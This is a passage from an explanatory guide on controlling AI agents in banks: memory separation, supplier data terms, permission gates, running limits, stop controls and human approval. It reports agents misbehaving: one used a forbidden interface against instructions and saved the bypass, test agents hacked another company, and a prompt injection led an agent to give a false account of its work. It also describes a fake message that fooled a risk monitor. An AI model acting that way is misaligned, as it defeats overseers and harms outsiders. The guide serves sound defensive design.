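The agent should search only the notes of the customer whose case it is handling. The harness should take the customer number from the case and add it to each memory search, so that the model cannot choose another number. To test this, staff can put a unique phrase in one test customer's notes and try to retrieve it while working on another test customer's case.

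General lessons can still leak information. After Marsh's case, the agent might note that "customers in hospital usually get the fee refunded, as with Marsh". If this note sits in a shared store, the agent could retrieve it in another customer's case and reveal that Marsh was ill. A person should review shared lessons and remove personal details before other sessions can use them. Fraud teams need to see patterns across customers, which strict separation hides, so the bank should look for those patterns in a separate system with its own access rights.

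### What a supplier may keep, and what it returns

If a supplier runs the agent, its servers may hold Marsh's letter, the retrieved passages and the saved notes. Under European and British data protection law, a supplier that processes personal data for a bank must follow the bank's documented instructions. If the supplier trains its own products on complaint letters without such an instruction, it breaks that duty and itself becomes responsible for the new use. The supplier agreement should forbid training on the bank's data and state how long the supplier keeps the model's inputs and outputs, including copies kept to detect misuse. A clause that allows the use of "anonymised" data needs care, because a free-text complaint can identify someone even without naming her.

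The bank can't test these promises fully from outside. It could plant a unique phrase and watch for it in the supplier's other products, but not finding it would prove little, so the bank also needs a right to inspect. Suppliers can also change how memory works. Murshed found that one release of Mem0 checked whether new information should update an existing entry, while a later release dropped this step. A bank that upgraded without being told of the change could start storing contradictory addresses for the same customer.

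When the relationship ends, the supplier must delete or return the personal data, whichever the bank chooses. DORA also requires contracts for technology services to provide for the return of data in an easily accessible format. For an agent's memory, the bank should ask for the text of every note and its fields, since embeddings are useless without the same embedding model. The supplier cannot return learned changes as a list of facts, so the bank should keep its own copy of any training examples. If the export omits the links between old and new entries, the next system will load two active addresses for Marsh. The bank can test for this problem before signing by exporting a test customer's notes, loading them into an empty system and asking where to send the customer's letters.

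## Actions: permissions checked before an agent acts

An agent can identify itself correctly, read the current policy, find the right customer and still propose a payment that nobody has authorised. To stop such a payment, the institution can set up gates, which are checks that must pass before the harness carries out a proposed action.

### One refund through the checks

Suppose the bank runs a second refund agent, which may refund small businesses up to £1,000 per charge without approval. A bakery complains that the bank charged it £900 for a card terminal it had already returned. The agent reads the case and outputs a tool call with the bakery's account number, the amount and the disputed charge. Software outside the model then runs four checks.

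| Check | Question | What the software finds | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this a registered agent in its approved deployment? | The certificate and the configuration match the register. | Refuse |
| Delegated authority | Do the customer, the employee and the task all allow this action? | The bakery disputed this charge, and the employee on the case handles business refunds. | Refuse |
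| Institutional rules | Do the bank's rules permit it, given the facts? | The terminal came back before the charge, and nobody has refunded it yet. | Refuse, or refer if a record is missing |
| Risk thresholds | Is the refund small and ordinary enough to go ahead without a person? | It is under £1,000, and today's refunds are within the daily cap. | Refer |

All four checks pass, so the software allows the refund. It would refuse a refund that breaks a rule, such as a second refund of the same charge, because nobody should pay it. It would refer a refund that crosses a threshold, such as one of £1,400, to a person because the refund may still be proper.

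The facts have to come from the bank's own systems. The agent's tool call may include a claim that the bakery returned the terminal on 3 March, but a misled model can produce false claims, so the software looks up the return itself. For delegated authority, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes the customer in the overlap of permissions described earlier, so an agent working on the bakery's complaint has no authority over a florist's account.

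### Singapore's SAFR paper

This sequence follows *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published with banks and fintechs on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means the time when the agent is working, as opposed to the design and testing beforehand. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components:

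- **Agent identity** ties each proposed action to an entry in a register of agents, before any other check.
- **The controls repository** holds the rules, drawn from law, the institution's policies, product terms and customers' instructions.
- **The disposition engine** compares the action with those rules and decides what happens to it.
- **The audit log** records every decision in a form that reveals tampering.

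The proposal passes between them in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The disposition engine has four possible outcomes: deny, escalate to a person, execute automatically, or observe. "Observe" lets the action proceed but flags it for monitoring, as Fintech News Singapore explains. A bank could use this outcome to learn how often a new rule would apply before enforcing it. Because "observe" doesn't stop the action, it is a poor choice for irreversible ones.

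The outcome depends on five factors listed in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026): reversibility, financial materiality, severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. The bakery's refund is small and fairly easy to correct. But if the agent normally makes five refunds a day and has already made forty this morning, the same refund becomes an anomaly and should go to a person. Boksic has a product to promote, since his company sells software that monitors traffic between systems, but he is right that a bank cannot detect an anomaly without a record of normal activity.

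SAFR is not supervisory guidance. It neither sets regulatory expectations nor indicates future ones, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), so a Singapore bank can ignore it without breaching any requirement. The law firm Charltons Quantum nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because earlier Singapore AI frameworks began as voluntary work with industry and later shaped supervision (*Singapore*). That is a forecast, but MAS is still working on SAFR. By October MAS had released an open-source reference implementation (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). In November its managing director announced a "know your agent" protocol, which would let a bank learn whom a customer's agent represents and what the customer has authorised it to do (The Straits Times, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns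 MAS chief*). The evidence for SAFR is less developed than its design, because its case studies come from industry participants, including Mastercard and Visa, which also helped to write the paper.

### No way around the gate

A bank can install such checks in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. In a native integration, the agent produces a governance record before each action. In a gateway, separate software intercepts the agent's outgoing requests. The gateway is safer where an outsider might manipulate the agent. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper warns that a sophisticated prompt injection could make an agent give a false but internally consistent account of its work. A bank that uses native integration should compare the agent's account with a separate record of what the agent sent.

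A gate also fails if the agent has another route to the same system. *Faramesh* (2026) therefore proposes a mandatory check that no action can bypass. For refunds, the bank can do this by giving the payment credential to the gateway instead of the agent. The refund system then rejects anything the agent sends directly.

This precaution matters because agents do find other routes. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes an agent in an open-source harness that found an interface outside the rules of its task environment. The agent used the interface despite an explicit instruction not to, and saved the bypass for reuse.

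*Faramesh* also requires that the same action, checked under the same policy in the same circumstances, always gets the same decision. The software first has to convert each request to a standard form. Otherwise "£900", "900.00" and "90000 pence" might get different decisions, and an agent that retried with different wording could eventually find one that passed. Because decisions are repeatable, an auditor can also replay an old one and check it.

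Hsu and colleagues regard the operating boundary, S(D), as the statement of limits that runtime checks should enforce. People outside the bank need that statement to tell what the checks are supposed to stop, and the bank cannot enforce the limits without the checks.

### The Runtime Assurance Contract

Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract is a proposed technical contract for how evidence should change an agent's authority during a task. It specifies the limits on the agent's actions, the components the agent may use, the people available to review its work, the record of each step, and the rules for what happens next. It also specifies mandatory gates, of which Zabolotnii lists six as a minimum.

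| Gate | Passes when | For a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | The boundary allows the action, or a person has approved it | The amount is under £1,000 |
| Context | The information needed is fresh and traceable | The fee policy is the current version |
| Evidence | The record is complete and its sources are valid | The charge and the returned terminal both have records |
| Eligibility | The component may do this task in this version | The bank has cleared this model version for refunds |
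| Supervision | A qualified person can complete any necessary review in time | A reviewer is on duty and has capacity |
| Resolution | No earlier failure remains open | A lookup that failed has since succeeded |

Each gate returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, or "unknown". The agent may act only if the contract's rules have selected "act" as the next step and

g₁ = g₂ = … = gₙ = 1

for all n gates that apply. One 0 or one "unknown" blocks the action, however good the other results are. Engineers cannot quietly declare a gate inapplicable, because the policy must state the scope of the exception and the reason for it.

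Zabolotnii gives the example of an agent that prepares a medication order. If the patient's medication list is out of date, the context gate fails and the system fetches a new list. The supervision gate then requires a qualified clinician who can respond in time, so the order goes to the clinician instead of the pharmacy. If no clinician is available, the system holds the order or stops. If the system had checked each tool call in isolation, every step could have passed.

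The contract also bars any learned component, such as an AI model that rates risk, from authorising a consequential action. A low confidence score may restrict what the agent can do, but a high score never overrides a failed gate.

### Why a weighted score can miss a single violation

Many systems combine warning signs into one risk score instead. Each signal m has a weight w, and the software allows the action if

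w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ < τ

where τ (tau) is the threshold at which it refuses. Zabolotnii takes his example from a vendor's introductory documentation, which uses weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. Another guide from the same vendor gives each hazard its own threshold, so the industry has no single practice.

The bank could apply those figures to three signals that are either 0 or 1:

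| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| The money would go to an account that does not belong to the customer | 0.45 |
| The amount is over the limit | 0.30 |
| The evidence is out of date | 0.25 |

A refund to a stranger's account scores 0.45, which is below 0.6, so the software allows it. The software also allows a refund that is over the limit and relies on old evidence, because it scores 0.55. Under the gate rule, the software refuses both.

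The two rules agree on every case only if τ is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. When no signal fires, the score is 0 and both rules allow the refund. If τ is 0.25 or less, any signal that fires brings the score to at least τ, so both rules refuse. But if τ is 0.26, a refund whose only fault is old evidence scores 0.25, so the score rule allows it while the gate rule refuses it.

The proof assumes that each signal can fire alone. If old evidence always occurred with an excessive amount, no refund would score exactly 0.25, and a higher threshold could give the same answers as the gates.

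When the threshold is set so that the score and a set of gates make the same decisions, any one signal is enough for a refusal, so the weights have no effect. Above that threshold, the score differs from the gates by letting some violations through.

Scores can still catch patterns that separate gates would miss, such as a new payee, an unusual hour and a slightly high amount, which may each be harmless but suspicious together. Zabolotnii accepts scores for monitoring and for deciding where a case should go. A bank can use a high score to refer a refund that passed every gate, as long as it never uses a low score to clear a refund that failed one. His proof covers only signals that are 0 or 1, so somebody still has to choose and test a cut-off for any detector that returns a probability.

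An AI model that produces the risk score can be manipulated. Zabolotnii cites a test of a system that pauses any tool call an AI monitor rates 3 or more out of 10 for risk. When the testers inserted a fake user message, the average rating of one harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and the rating was below 3 in 12 of 30 runs.

### The experiments

Zabolotnii compared the two rules on cases in which a coding agent proposes a change to a file. The gates check whether the file is in the permitted area, whether the change contains a secret such as a password, and whether it weakens the program's tests. A change that weakens the tests should require human review.

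He built 174 cases, 87 of them harmless controls and 87 with a planted fault, which he calls an injection. Of the injections, 63 should be blocked and 24 sent to human review. GPT-5.5, another company's AI model, then wrote 124 more cases from the stated policy without seeing the gates' code or the earlier cases. The table counts how often each rule gave the wrong answer.

| Wrong answer | Gates | Score at the published setting | Score tuned in hindsight |
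|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed, but should have blocked (63 cases) | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Allowed, but needed review (24 cases) | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Refused, but harmless (87 cases) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Allowed an injection in the second set (79 cases) | 35 | 78 | 35 |

The score failed badly at its published setting, as expected from the arithmetic. When Zabolotnii tuned the weights and thresholds, the score gave the same answer as the gates on every case in 30 of the 114 settings he tried.

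The gates let through 7 of the 24 review cases on the first run. Zabolotnii then improved the check on tests and reran it on the cases that had exposed the problem, so the later count of zero let through is less impressive than it looks.

The second set measures how much the gates miss when somebody else writes the cases. Of the 35 injections they let through, 2 came from a fault in the test set-up, 11 were placeholder passwords that the secret scanner deliberately ignores, and 6 were outside what the check on tests was meant to cover. Setting aside the 17 deliberate or out-of-scope cases leaves 62 injections, of which the gates wrongly admitted 16, or about a quarter. Some of these contained passwords inside database addresses, which the scanner did not recognise. The tuned score missed the same cases because it used the same detectors, and a better rule for combining signals does not help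 when no detector fires.

Synthetic cases suit this kind of comparison because both rules receive identical inputs. They can also reveal a missing detector and show whether software follows its specification. But because the author chose the cases, they cannot show how often real agents propose forbidden actions, and a result of 56 out of 63 does not mean that scores fail 89% of the time in live use. The number of cases can also mislead. An earlier version of the study reported 280 cases, until a review found that most were near-copies.

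Zabolotnii also tested the full contract on 18 hand-written sequences in which facts changed partway through. It gave the expected result in all of them, while gates with no memory of earlier steps did so in 12. On 72 simulated attempts to merge code, two AI judges' labels matched the contract's decisions every time, but they also matched those of a conventional system built to the same policy. The experiments support mandatory gates and remembered approvals, but they give no reason to prefer this contract over another careful implementation.

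A bank should have someone other than the engineers who built its permission checks write the test cases. It should expect the tests to find gaps, and it should keep some cases hidden from the engineers until they have finished fixing those gaps.

### Limits that add up

A gate that checks each refund separately can approve many refunds that add up to a large loss. Suppose a faulty update makes the business refund agent accept every complaint about card terminals, and it proposes twenty refunds of £900 in one morning. Each is under the £1,000 limit, so the bank pays £18,000. If there were also a daily cap of £10,000, the software would approve the first eleven refunds, which total £9,900. It would stop the twelfth, which would bring the total to £10,800, and refer it to a person.

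The check needs a running total. The software allows a refund of x only if

x ≤ 1,000  and  S + H + x ≤ 10,000

where S is the amount paid in the period and H is the amount set aside for refunds still in progress. H matters when several copies of the agent work at once. If two copies read the total after ten refunds, both see £9,000, both conclude that £900 will fit, and together they take the bank to £10,800.

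*Context Is Not Authority* (2026), which concerns agents in financial markets, describes how to avoid such clashes by reserving what an action needs before executing it. The software quotes the action, makes the reservation, confirms the hold, gives final authorisation, then executes or blocks the action and reconciles the result. For the refund cap, the software would reserve £900 of the day's remaining allowance, and no other copy could then use that £900. If the refund system rejects the payment, the software releases the hold. If the system doesn't respond, the hold stays until somebody knows whether the money left.

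The wording of a cap also affects which payments it stops. If the cap resets at midnight, the agent can pay £9,900 just before and another £9,900 just after, so a rolling 24-hour period is better. If the cap applies to each copy of the agent separately, ten copies can pay £99,000. A customer could split one £2,700 claim into three of £900, so the agent also needs a limit per customer.

To set the cap, the bank has to estimate how long a fault could go unnoticed. If wrong refunds usually come to light after three days, a daily cap of £10,000 allows a loss of almost £30,000. A lower cap reduces the loss but sends more legitimate refunds to staff for review on busy days. If staff raise the cap every afternoon to clear the queue, it effectively no longer limits the loss.

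### Combined actions and changing facts

Running totals handle repetition of one action, but different actions can also combine badly. For example, one agent might update customers' bank details while another pays refunds. A fraudster who controls the bakery's email account could ask the first agent to change the account that receives refunds, and ask the second for the £900. Each request may pass its own gate. A rule that blocks refunds for 48 hours after a change of details, unless a person approves, would catch this. The rule works only if the refund gate has access to the other agent's actions, so the gate should record events by customer, not by agent or session.

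Facts can also change between the check and the payment. The software may approve the refund at 10:00, and a member of staff may pay it by hand at 10:02, before the agent's payment leaves at 10:05. This is a reason to have a final authorisation immediately before execution, as in *Context Is Not Authority*. Zabolotnii applies the same principle to human decisions. An approval covers only the versions of the action, rules and evidence that the reviewer saw, and it lapses if any of them changes before the agent acts.

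### Undoing what an agent did

The system can roll back some changes, for example by restoring the text of a case note that the agent overwrote. It usually can't roll back a payment, so the bank must compensate with a second action, such as asking the bakery to return the money, which the bakery may already have spent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* identifies payments as the field where this problem has the greatest consequences.

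The bank therefore needs to plan the reversal before it gives the agent the tool. For each type of action, it should record the earlier state, the steps that undo the change, how long those steps remain possible and who carries them out. It also has to check that the reversal works, including for the customer's statement and any letter sent automatically. Reversal needs its own gates, because an agent free to "correct" any refund could take money out of customers' accounts.

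A delay can make a hard-to-undo action easy to cancel. If the bank holds each automatic refund for two hours, staff who notice a fault at 11:00 can cancel every refund the agent has approved since 09:00. The bakery waits slightly longer for its money, which is acceptable for most refunds, but a similar delay would be unacceptable for an agent that blocks stolen cards.

Retries also create errors that somebody has to reverse. If the connection fails after the agent sends a refund but before the reply arrives, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. If it tries again, the bakery may receive £1,800. Engineers prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the refund system pay only once per number. The software must create the number, because a model might invent a new one for each attempt, and the refund system would then pay again.

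When an action cannot be undone, the safest control is to withhold the agent's ability to take it. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for communications and media, treats reversibility as one of the factors that determine an agent's risk, and suggests limiting access to tools at the planning stage. Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, goes further, arguing in The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026) that users should never give an agent standing access to anything where it could do damage it cannot undo. Because his rule covers only standing access, a bank could still grant access for one approved transaction and withdraw it afterwards.

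### Stopping the agent

Revoking an agent's credentials ends its access, but work already under way may continue. A stop control therefore also has to deal with refunds waiting in a queue. The bank should decide in advance whether stopping the agent cancels them, pauses them or lets them finish, because staff will have no time to work this out in an emergency. Half-completed tasks also need a safe state. For a refund, that might mean holding the payment and adding a note that sends the case to a person.

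Staff might need to halt one agent, every agent that uses the refund tool, or every agent on the platform, so it helps to have a separate switch for each. If the only switch turns off everything, they may hesitate to use it over a few odd refunds.

Since faults also occur at night, software should trigger some stops automatically, for instance after five refused refunds in ten minutes or when the refund total reaches twice its usual level by noon. False alarms interrupt good service, so the bank can set the first trigger to pause the agent and alert staff, and reserve a full stop for stronger signs of a fault. The agent must not be able to change its own limits, reset the trigger or restart itself.

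A stop control is useful only if somebody knows that the agent needs stopping, and an agent can do harm before it goes live. On 22 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had independently hacked into another company's systems during testing, according to The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*.

One incident at an AI developer is relevant to a bank's controls because the agents were only being tested and an outside company was still harmed. It is a poor guide to how often a bank's refund agent might misbehave. A bank should cut off a test agent's access to outside systems, and have the stop control working and somebody watching before the first test.

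### Action terms and their tests

The bank can write these limits as requirements for its engineers or for a supplier. The figures come from the business refund agent, except the time allowed for a stop, which is an example.

| Term | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One route | Every refund passes through the gates, and the agent holds no credential for the refund system. | Send a refund directly from the agent's server. The refund system must reject it. |
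| Unknown means no | A missing or failed check blocks the refund or refers it to a person. | Switch off the customer-records service and submit a valid refund. |
| Running limits | All copies together may refund £1,000 per charge and £10,000 in any 24 hours. | Submit twenty refunds of £900 through several copies at once. Exactly eleven may pay. |
| Pay once | Repeating a request never repeats the payment. | Cut the connection after the request leaves, then let the agent retry. |
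| Reversal | Each action has an owner, written steps and a deadline for undoing it. | Reverse a test refund and check every record it changed. |
| Stop | The agent starts nothing new within one minute, and queued refunds wait for staff. | Press the switch during a busy test and count later payments. |

"Unknown means no" is the most likely of these terms to cause trouble in daily use. If the records service fails for an afternoon, the bakery and every other customer must wait for a person. Zabolotnii warns that such blocking can cause harm by delaying care, denying service and making access to scarce reviewers unequal, but he did not measure these harms in his experiments.

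The right response to a failed check also depends on the action. A late refund is an inconvenience, but if an agent refuses to freeze a stolen card, the thief can keep spending. The bank might let that agent freeze a card temporarily when a check returns "unknown" and require staff to confirm or lift the freeze within minutes. It would need enough staff on duty to do this.

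## Human approval and whether it works as a control

Many of the controls described so far end by sending a case to a person. The payments agent depends on this more than most agents do. It drafts repairs to failed payments, and an operator such as Maria Okafor decides whether each payment goes out. Her approval protects the bank only if she would refuse a bad repair.

### Four points at which a person can step in

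| Arrangement | What the operator does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Judges every repair before the payment leaves | She tires, and every payment waits for her |
| Approval of a batch | Looks over a list of 50 repairs and releases them together | She overlooks one wrong repair among 49 right ones |
| Intervention on request | Takes over when the agent or a rule asks for help | The agent doesn't recognise that it needs help, or she comes to the case cold |
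| Notice after the event | Learns what the agent did and reverses it if necessary | Nobody can undo the action |

If one of the 50 repairs in a batch is wrong and Okafor opens ten at random, she has a one-in-five chance of opening the wrong one. Batch approval therefore suits actions that are alike and easy to undo. For intervention on request, Hsu and colleagues would measure the handoff, including how long the person takes to respond and to gain proper control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

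*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing the arrangement according to risk. Routine, reversible actions go ahead, and the software logs them. Medium-risk actions trigger a notice and a short period to cancel, such as 30 seconds. Costly or irreversible actions wait for approval, which fits the Financial Stability Board's advice to tie approval to risk. Releasing a payment belongs in the last group.

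Requiring human approval for every action would weaken the control. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a coding agent that refers five actions a day to its reviewer with one that refers five hundred. After three hundred harmless requests, a tired reviewer may approve a malicious one. The paper models this effect without testing human reviewers, so it offers a plausible mechanism but no measured error rate.

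### What the operator has to see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. A payments screen would have the same fault if Okafor had to approve "update payee on 7301" with no further detail. She needs to see the payee's name, the old and new account numbers, the amount, and the record the new number came from. If the customer has saved two payees called J. Patel, the screen should show both.

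These details should come directly from the bank's systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks using harmless-looking summaries to win a reviewer's approval. If the agent writes the summary, anyone who misleads the agent can also mislead Okafor.

More detail does not always help. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing such information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. In some experiments reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations made people rely too much on AI. In others, they reduced over-reliance because checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. In a study of physicians, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing the model's reasoning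 did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, although the estimates were very imprecise. A link to the directory entry would probably help Okafor more than a paragraph defending the agent's choice.

The screen could hide the agent's proposal until the approver has chosen the payee herself. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. This step would use up much of the time the agent saves, so the bank might reserve it for large payments.

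### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose Okafor approves every repair within two seconds. She would have approved any proposal, so in practice the agent decides which payments go out. It is working at T3, although the bank's documents put it at T2. The bank may be worse off than if it had planned for T3, because it has not tested how a person would take over.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that operators checked the repairs carefully. If 99% of repairs are right, a careful operator will also accept about 99% of them. The bank has to find out what operators do with the wrong ones.

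| Measure | Possible warning | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | It falls from three minutes to 20 seconds while acceptance stays the same | A better screen makes checking quicker |
| Edits | Operators never correct a detail | The drafts need no correction |
| Rejections | Operators reject nothing for a month | Every repair was right |
| Planted errors | Operators approve many repairs that the bank made wrong on purpose | The planted errors were unusually hard to spot |

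*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends watching for review time that falls while approval rates hold steady, or that fails to rise as the work becomes more complex. Time alone is weak evidence of careful review. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not, though those who spent longer on the whole task did better once the researchers controlled for other factors. A sudden fall in review time should therefore prompt questions, but steady review times don't show that reviewers are paying attention.

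### Planting errors

Planted errors test attention more directly. Software copies a correct repair, changes the account number and puts the altered copy in Okafor's queue. If she rejects it, she has caught the error. If she approves it, a gate in the payment-release system recognises the copy and blocks it before any money moves. The software then tells her about the test, and the genuine repair returns to the queue. The bank has to test the gate before planting any errors, because a failure would send real money to the wrong account.

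Suppose the bank plants two errors on each of 20 working days and the operators catch 34 of the 40. The detection rate is 34 ÷ 40 = 85%. Forty is a small sample, so the bank should also calculate how far the true rate could plausibly be from 85%. The Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, gives the two ends of a 95% interval as

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.85, n is 40 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 71% to 93%. If the agent drafts eight wrong repairs a day, operators would miss about one a day at 85% but more than two at 71%.

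The share of errors that people catch also depends on the kind of error. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues corrected 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong part of a table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules. A bank that tests its operators only with mistyped digits will therefore overestimate how well they catch errors. It should also plant cases where the agent has chosen the wrong J. Patel, or has made a correct-looking repair to a payment that the sanctions team is holding.

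Half the participants in the experiment had to supply the right value whenever they marked one as wrong, and they marked fewer errors than the other half. If Okafor has to find the right account number to reject a repair, approving it becomes the easier choice, so the screen should let her send it back with one click. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

### Having enough reviewers

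Reviewing 400 repairs at three minutes each takes 20 hours. If an operator can do six productive hours of review a day, the bank needs four operators (20 ÷ 6 = 3.3), who can review up to 480 repairs a day. If one is ill, the other three can review 360, and 40 have to wait. If the three try to finish all 400, they have 2.7 minutes for each.

The bank should decide beforehand what happens to the 40. Under the supervision gate described earlier, the system holds or stops any repair that no qualified person can review in time. Zabolotnii adds that a missed deadline must never count as approval. He also wants the contract to name the reviewer's role and credentials and to limit the queue and workload. The number of operators therefore limits how many payments the agent can help repair.

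Six hours of near-identical decisions may also be too many. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI, so they keep the skill to judge it. Both measures reduce the hours available for review, so the staffing calculation should allow for them.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware of this bias.

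*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated, and a real one might make fewer mistakes or different ones.

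Other studies found weaker effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point and the general public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. An operator who distrusts the agent in the same way will send back good repairs and delay payments. The study did not test whether people miss problems that the AI fails to mention.

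Payments operators are trained staff doing their own job, which should help, but the same was true of the radiologists. How easily a reviewer can check the answer probably matters more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. Comparing an account number with a directory entry is much easier than reading a mammogram, if the screen shows the entry.

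### Field data on approving agents

The most detailed data on approving agents' actions comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. People apparently think harder about a whole plan than about one in a long series of small steps.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, which uses an AI model to classify each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 it allowed, so adding human review to the automatic check would have raised the total caught only from 937 to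 943.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it has a stake in them. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not for what. Operators whose main job is review may do much better than programmers whose work the prompts interrupt. The decline within a session still gives the bank a reason to compare detection rates early and late in an operator's day.

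Some users stop approving individual actions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong, but *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the users had let the agent act without asking.

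### Objections to measuring reviewers

Recording every decision and its timing is close surveillance of staff. An operator who fears for her job may reject good repairs or leave each screen open for three minutes. Hsu and colleagues accept that these measures need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. The 20 days would also produce too little data to judge individuals, because each of the four operators would see only about ten planted errors. If one operator catches seven, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate is roughly 40% to 89%, which doesn't distinguish her from a colleague who catches nine.

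The bank can tell staff that it plants errors without revealing which ones, report results for the team, and respond to a bad month by reducing the workload or improving the screen. It should also count the good repairs that operators reject. Team results can hide one person who approves everything, so a manager may sometimes need to see an individual's record, under conditions the bank should agree with staff in advance.

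Planted errors are also artificial. Operators may learn to recognise them, or stay unusually alert because they expect them. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether such tests predict how people handle unusual cases in real work. The bank can base planted errors on mistakes its agent has made, and have a second operator recheck a random sample of approved repairs. Rechecking finds real errors, but slowly. If 2% of repairs are wrong and operators catch 85% of those, about 0.3% of approved repairs are wrong, and a sample of 400 would contain about one. The bank would need thousands of rechecks to estimate the rate well, so planted errors remain useful.

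### When an automatic safe state is better

A safe state is a condition in which the system can stop without doing further harm. For a failed payment, that usually means leaving the money where it is and returning the case to the queue. A program could hold every repair whose account number does not match the payee's name in the bank's directory, and it would apply that check the same way to the 400th repair as to the first.

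An automatic hold is better than a tired reviewer when software can decide the question from reliable records, waiting does little harm, and the bank has tested the hold, including what happens when the directory is unavailable. The bank can run the same 40 planted errors through the rule and compare its results with the operators'. If the rule stops every error the operators catch and some they miss, their review of that point adds only delay. If the operators catch errors the rule lets through, such as a payment the customer has cancelled by phone, the bank needs both the rule and the review.

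A good result would not justify letting the agent release payments itself, because that would change its operating boundary and the bank would have to make and test a new claim. The rule can instead remove bad repairs before they reach the operators, so they can focus on cases that need judgement. The hold also needs a deadline for a person to review the case, because someone may need the payment to cover their rent.

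Automatic checks that rely on an AI model need more caution than a directory match. The software developer Simon Willison points out that Anthropic's check would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that an earlier version missed more than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

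### Approval terms and their tests

| Term | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Informed approval | The screen shows the payee, both account numbers, the amount and the source, all from the bank's systems. | Have a test agent describe a wrong repair as correct. The screen must still show the true values. |
| Capacity | Operators have at least three minutes for each repair, and the rest wait. | Queue 600 test repairs for three operators. About 240 must still be waiting at the end of the day. |
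| No default approval | Silence or a missed deadline never releases a payment. | Leave a test repair untouched until its deadline passes. |
| Lapse on change | An approval ends if the repair changes. | Alter the account number between approval and release. |
| Detection floor | The lower end of the 95% interval for planted errors is at least 80%. | Plant 40 errors and calculate the interval. |
| Protected results | Managers use results to improve the work, and see individual records only under agreed conditions. | Check who has opened individual records and why. |

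The operators who caught 34 of 40 planted errors fail the 80% floor. Their raw rate is 85%, but the bank uses the lower end of the interval, which is 71%. They would have to catch 37 to pass. If they caught 85% of 400 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 81% to 88% and they would pass, but planting 400 errors at two a day would take 200 working days. A bank that wants an answer sooner has to plant more errors each day, which takes up more of the operators' time, or accept a less certain result.

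## Logs and records that reconstruct what an agent did

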